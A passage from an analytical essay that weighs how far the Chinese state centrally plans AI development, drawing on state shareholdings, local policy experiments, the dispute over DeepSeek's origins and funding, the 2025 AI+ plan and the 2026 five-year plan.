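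| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Fines, investigations, rules on algorithms |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022 | Looser rules |
| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | At the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | Unsettled, with signs of tightening |

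The best evidence that control loosened is the history of the 2023 rules on generative AI. That April, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for specific changes. Companies lobbied more quietly, especially Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to invited users. The final version, released in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, signed it second, ahead of five other agencies. Singer and Sheehan take this as a sign that growth had become a higher priority relative to control.

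The rules remained burdensome, and developers still had to register their services. The Cyberspace Administration registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The rules took effect in mid-August 2023, so the 2023 figure covers only four and a half months. The monthly rate rose less sharply than the annual totals, from about 14 to 20.

In March 2023 the Party took charge of science policy, which gave it more power to plan research, but by July regulators had relaxed their demands on AI companies. These changes do not fit easily with a single trend towards central control.

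The theory of a cycle rests on only three completed eras. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, but their first era combined steady growth with a sense of being behind. They also acknowledge that the theory is of little help in predicting what comes next, now that Chinese AI is strong and the economy is weak.

### Small stakes and local permits

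State ownership of AI companies would be one possible sign that the state plans what they invent. Cheng and Lim, two legal scholars, looked at the 15 companies that the science ministry named as its AI "national team" between 2017 and 2019. At the end of 2024, state bodies owned an average of 6.17 per cent of each company. Ten had no state shareholding, while the state held 41.6 per cent of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras.

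These figures understate the state's presence because they generally cover only the parent company. Tencent's figure is zero, although a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Such "golden shares", often just 1 per cent, can carry a veto over investments and senior appointments. At the speech-recognition company iFlytek, state-owned China Mobile nominates at least one member of a committee that advises the board on strategy and research priorities, which is closer to planning research than fining a company is. Cheng and Lim conclude that the state has a say in strategy while private managers, often the founders, run the companies.

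The list is also too old to include newer companies such as DeepSeek. Low state ownership does not show that the state lacks the power to restrain companies, since regulators did not need to own Ant to stop its share sale.

The Party has another channel into companies through its cells, which are groups of Party members among the staff. Wu writes in *Techno-Federalism* (2025) that these cells supervise board decisions and that their number has risen dramatically. More than 48 per cent of all registered companies had a cell by 2018, and more than 92 per cent of large companies had one by 2023. These figures do not show how much the Party's presence grew, because the second leaves out small companies, many of which lack the three Party members that a cell requires.

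Wu accepts that authority over AI is more centralised in China than in the United States, but finds that Chinese local governments have been pivotal in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it. Cheng and Lim give the example of driverless taxis. In 2017 the science ministry had assigned autonomous driving to Baidu. In March 2022 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to ask for policies that would bring such cars to market faster. That August, Baidu got permission to run fully driverless taxis in Wuhan, although China had no national law on who is liable when one crashes. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 autonomous taxis there, and one of them had hit a pedestrian. The central government had assigned Baidu the field, but the company and the city did most to decide when and where the cars went on the road.

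## DeepSeek and the dispute over the state's part in its success

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Anyone could modify or sell it without paying a fee, according to Intel 471's *DeepSeek AI poses cybersecurity risks* (2025). It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 model at a small fraction of the price, as Mok wrote in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. A week after the release, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost 18 per cent of its market value, or $589 billion, in a day.

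Both sides of the debate about central planning cited DeepSeek as evidence, but they were often answering different questions: whether the state created the company or planned its work, whether officials embraced it only after it succeeded, and whether they control it now, regardless of who created it.

### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and became known in finance. He set up High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to decide what to trade, in 2015 according to Newsday (2025), or in 2016 according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025), and founded DeepSeek two years later.

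In July 2024 Liang gave an interview to a Chinese business publication, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*. He said that he had no plans to raise capital, and that the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China was a problem but money had never been one. His staff were mostly new graduates and doctoral students from top universities, and nobody on the team behind the company's V2 model had returned from abroad. One of DeepSeek's main inventions, which cut the memory a model needs to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount, began as a young researcher's own idea.

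By this account, a private founder chose the goal, a private fund paid for the work and the researchers chose their own problems, so the state did none of the things central planning involves. Most of the account comes from Liang, but he gave it to a Chinese publication six months before R1, when he had little reason to hide state backing from Americans. *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* quotes a researcher named Zhang, who saw DeepSeek as part of a new generation of Chinese companies that put long-term technical progress ahead of quick profits.

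DeepSeek's funding is harder to trace. Matthew Johnson, who later argued that Beijing was pursuing AGI, collected the available figures in February 2025 in the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*. High-Flyer had spent more than 1 billion yuan on two computing clusters by 2021 and may have put another 3 billion yuan into DeepSeek at the start, about $550 million altogether. Johnson also cited an industry estimate that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers before R1. That would leave about $1 billion unexplained. High-Flyer may have supplied it later, or the estimate may be too high, but the public figures do not rule out state money.

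In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported, based on Chinese corporate filings, that Liang held a majority stake in a partnership that owned 99 per cent of DeepSeek, and that High-Flyer had provided $420 million of initial funding. The committee considered DeepSeek a profound threat to American security, so it had good reason to report a state owner if it had found one.

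Singer and Sheehan also pointed to the government's behaviour, describing China's leaders in their July 2025 paper as "seemingly surprised by their developers' success". In a newsletter post that September, *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan wrote that regulators had basically blocked the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of 2023, and that the government fully embraced AI companies only after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Even China's AI community rarely mentioned the firm before December 2024, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek*.

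That last claim is a little too strong, since DeepSeek's low prices had forced ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to cut theirs in May 2024. The leaders' surprise is also an inference, hence the word "seemingly". Johnson cites a Xinhua report of 20 January 2025 on a meeting between Liang and Premier Li Qiang. R1 came out the same day, so officials must have invited Liang before the model made him famous abroad. They already knew about the company, though they may not have expected R1 to be so good.

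### Signs of official favour

Radio Free Asia (2025), a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported a week after R1's release that DeepSeek had strong connections with the Communist Party. It cited as evidence High-Flyer's listing in December 2023 as a "national high-tech enterprise", which brings lower taxes and research subsidies. Johnson used the same status as one of his indicators, but he added in a note that 13,191 companies in Zhejiang province held it in 2023. High-Flyer may well have received some public money this way, on the same terms as thousands of other companies.

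Johnson proposed three early signs that officials and analysts could have used to predict DeepSeek's success: official recognition, closeness to national research institutions and a network of capable corporate affiliates. Besides the high-tech listing, he noted that DeepSeek's Beijing subsidiary was one of thirty main drafters of a national data-security standard. The subsidiary's office and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute were on the same street, at numbers 2 and 6. People in online forums speculated that the academy was behind the company, but Johnson wrote that no available evidence confirmed this. High-Flyer's research centre in the same district shared an address with Google and Intel.

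DeepSeek drew its intellectual property from five affiliated companies, at least some of them under Liang's control. These affiliates help explain how a young firm could have so much expertise, but a private group can have a complicated structure without any help from the state. Johnson called the effect of official backing "debatable" and thought that private companies might be more capable than state institutions. His indicators show that parts of the government had recognised High-Flyer and DeepSeek before R1, but not that the government created either company, and he did not say that it had.

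Other writers looked for the state's contribution in Hangzhou. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) placed DeepSeek and High-Flyer in a heavily subsidised technology corridor there. A month later, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* attributed the success of DeepSeek and five other local companies to decades of support from the province, the city and its districts. This support may have made Hangzhou a better place to start a technology company, but few of the many firms in subsidised districts produce anything comparable to R1.

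Hangzhou has a computing voucher programme that reimburses AI developers for renting computers to train their models. The Cipher Brief puts its budget at up to 250 million yuan a year and describes it as a clue that American intelligence should have followed. Even the full 250 million yuan would be a twelfth of what High-Flyer reportedly put into DeepSeek at the start.

If local support was decisive, DeepSeek would be a success for the industrial policy of a city and a province, the kind of local policy the fragmentation critics had been describing since 2018. ChinaTalk's *How Hangzhou Spawned Deepseek and Unitree* complained that most commentators saw DeepSeek as either a symbol of China's technological prowess or a lone disruptor of a top-down system, two accounts that left out the city's role.

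### Courted and confined

There is much less doubt that officials embraced DeepSeek after R1. The January meeting with Li Qiang was a general consultation on the government's annual work report, and the other guests included people from education, culture, health and sport. In mid-February Liang attended a symposium on private business in Beijing, according to the Hangzhou government's *'Six Little Dragons of Hangzhou' usher in new era of technological innovation* (2025). Xi Jinping addressed it. Such invitations show official favour and perhaps gave Liang a chance to influence policy, but they don't show who makes decisions at DeepSeek.

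State-owned companies and local governments hurried to use DeepSeek's models, many of them despite heavy debts. Singer and Sheehan compared this to the rush to buy AI after the 2017 plan. Private investors did not follow, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. The Party meanwhile presented DeepSeek's success as a credit to its own model of technological development, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*.

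Officials also began to restrict the company. Singer and Sheehan relay reports that the Zhejiang authorities screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. Singer and Sheehan also mention instructions for China's leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

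These reports are the most direct evidence that the state has power over DeepSeek. If they are accurate, officials can decide who may invest in the company and whether its researchers may leave the country. But the restrictions came after R1, so they cannot explain it. They also protect the researchers' knowledge but do not direct their work. The authorities that reportedly screened the investors were provincial, and it is unclear how far they were acting on orders from Beijing.

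In a submission on 13 March 2025 to the White House, which was preparing a national AI plan, OpenAI (2025) described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". It gave no figure or source for the subsidies. It argued that DeepSeek was state-controlled because Chinese law could compel the company to hand over users' data and the Party could make it manipulate its models to cause harm. The law does give the authorities this kind of leverage over every AI company in China, but that does not show that they have used it on DeepSeek.

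OpenAI was also writing about a competitor. It suggested that countries wanting full access to American AI technology might have to ban Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks. The Internet Governance Project (2025) accused it of playing "the geopolitical card" and compared the submission to earlier American campaigns against Huawei and TikTok. OpenAI wrote that the Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, the final deadline in the 2017 plan. OpenAI cited this goal in arguing for domestic policies, including federal protection from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted material.

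The House committee's report of 16 April gave more evidence, mostly of state control. It found that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company, but acknowledged that the extent of the transmission was unconfirmed. The press release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), was less careful and said that the data went to the Chinese Communist Party. The report also cited a test in which the chatbot suppressed or altered its answers on 85 per cent of politically sensitive topics. This shows that the state shapes the answers DeepSeek's products may give, as it does with other Chinese chatbots.

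The committee gave less evidence that the state had helped create DeepSeek. It pointed to the subsidised corridor in Hangzhou, to military research by one of Liang's university teachers, and to ties with Zhejiang Lab, a research institute founded by the province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. It cited the articles by Brazil and Johnson for the last two points. These claims thus passed from a think tank to Congress in two months and gained authority, although the committee had added no evidence for them.

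The committee's own explanation of R1 also had little to do with Chinese planning. It thought DeepSeek was highly likely to have trained its model on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, in breach of their owners' terms. It also cited an estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, some of which American law barred from sale to China. If this is true, DeepSeek owed part of its success to American technology, which a private company could have obtained without orders from Beijing.

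### A national plan and empty local treasuries

On 26 August 2025 the State Council published the AI+ plan, which the National Development and Reform Commission had drafted. The plan is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Sheehan asked several people, including some Chinese people with a background in law or policy, whether these rates applied to the six areas or the whole economy, and got different answers. He predicted that American politicians would quote the targets anyway as proof that China had a plan to dominate.

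Sheehan now called such documents "call-and-response" policies, extending his earlier "wish list" argument from local officials to profit-seeking companies and investors. He thought this approach worked after 2017 because China had plenty of money. But by 2025 local governments had lost much of their income from land sales, and government revenue had fallen from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent. Private investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and many investors were still wary after the crackdown on technology companies.

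Sheehan also gave reasons he might be wrong. The richest places, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, still had money and were the most likely to lead. The plan gave officials political cover to experiment, and it might encourage courts to let AI companies train on copyrighted works, which would cost the government nothing. On balance, he still expected the plan to achieve less than its predecessors. He thought that if AI did spread quickly through China's economy, it would be because of an economic recovery, cheaper technology and persistent entrepreneurs.

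This is a forecast, and no one can judge a ten-year plan by its first months. But the argument about money helps separate influence from planning, because local governments' lack of money would matter much less if the central government were itself paying for the AI+ plan.

Sheehan and Johnson both accepted that the central government had set the direction, but they disagreed about the plan's purpose. Johnson saw it as part of a centralised pursuit of AGI. Sheehan pointed out that it did not mention AGI as a driver of change and contained little about the most advanced models, although he could not rule out a secret programme.

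Meanwhile the provinces responded much as they had after 2017. Liaoning, whose target for its core AI industry in 2020 had been 6 billion yuan, now wanted an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, though "core AI industry" and "AI industry" may be different categories. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports that the Party secretary of Guangxi, a region of little importance to Chinese AI, said the region could not be absent from the field.

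Fu collected complaints about this from inside the Chinese establishment. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that the provinces did not need to duplicate one another's projects and warned of overcapacity and bad debts. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, warned local governments against blindly supporting new industries with tax breaks and investment. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

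The complaints are hard to reconcile with the view that Beijing assigns each province its part, but the provinces were crowding into industries that the central government had praised. Officials in Beijing could interest every province in AI more easily than they could get some of them to stop pursuing it.

### Orchestrated competition

In the summer of 2026, Farrell Gregory and Samuel Hammond tried to combine the two readings in *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, published in American Affairs. In their account, the central government sets priorities, provides some of the money and coordinates infrastructure, while the provinces compete to deliver results. For example, a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan requires provinces to contribute their own money. Cities outbid one another with computing vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost.

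"Orchestration" suggests more order than Gregory and Hammond describe. They write that central planning forced western provinces such as Guizhou to specialise in data centres. Later, they write that the provinces with specialised roles received no instructions from Beijing and developed those roles because of their natural resources and existing industries. Guizhou's early start in cloud computing fits the second statement better. Gregory and Hammond also found that most local officials adopt the same policies, and concluded that the central government had not yet settled on a single approach to developing AI.

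The five-year plan of March 2026 tested some of these views. Local governments had been racing to build data centres, often with little regard for demand or grid capacity. The plan calls for the "orderly construction of computing infrastructure". In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China interpreted this as Beijing reasserting its authority to plan where data centres go. Xi's complaint of the previous July had therefore become national policy, although provinces that had ignored earlier signals might also ignore the plan.

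Schaefer also explained that the government would intervene in data centres because it could still reduce waste there, whereas advanced chips had become an engineering problem that officials could do little more to speed up. MERICS had likewise found that the government's role differed considerably between chips, models and applications. A writer who looks mainly at data centres will therefore see more central planning than one who looks at DeepSeek's research.

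The plan gives Johnson's view some support because it calls for exploring the development of AGI, which moves the idea from local policy into a leading national document. But a call to explore AGI falls well short of a funded national programme. Paul Triolo, who had helped to translate the 2017 plan, wrote in the same forum that China's five-year plans had long ago become high-level guidance. Ben Murphy of CSET noted that the new plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods, partners and spending, even on state-funded projects.
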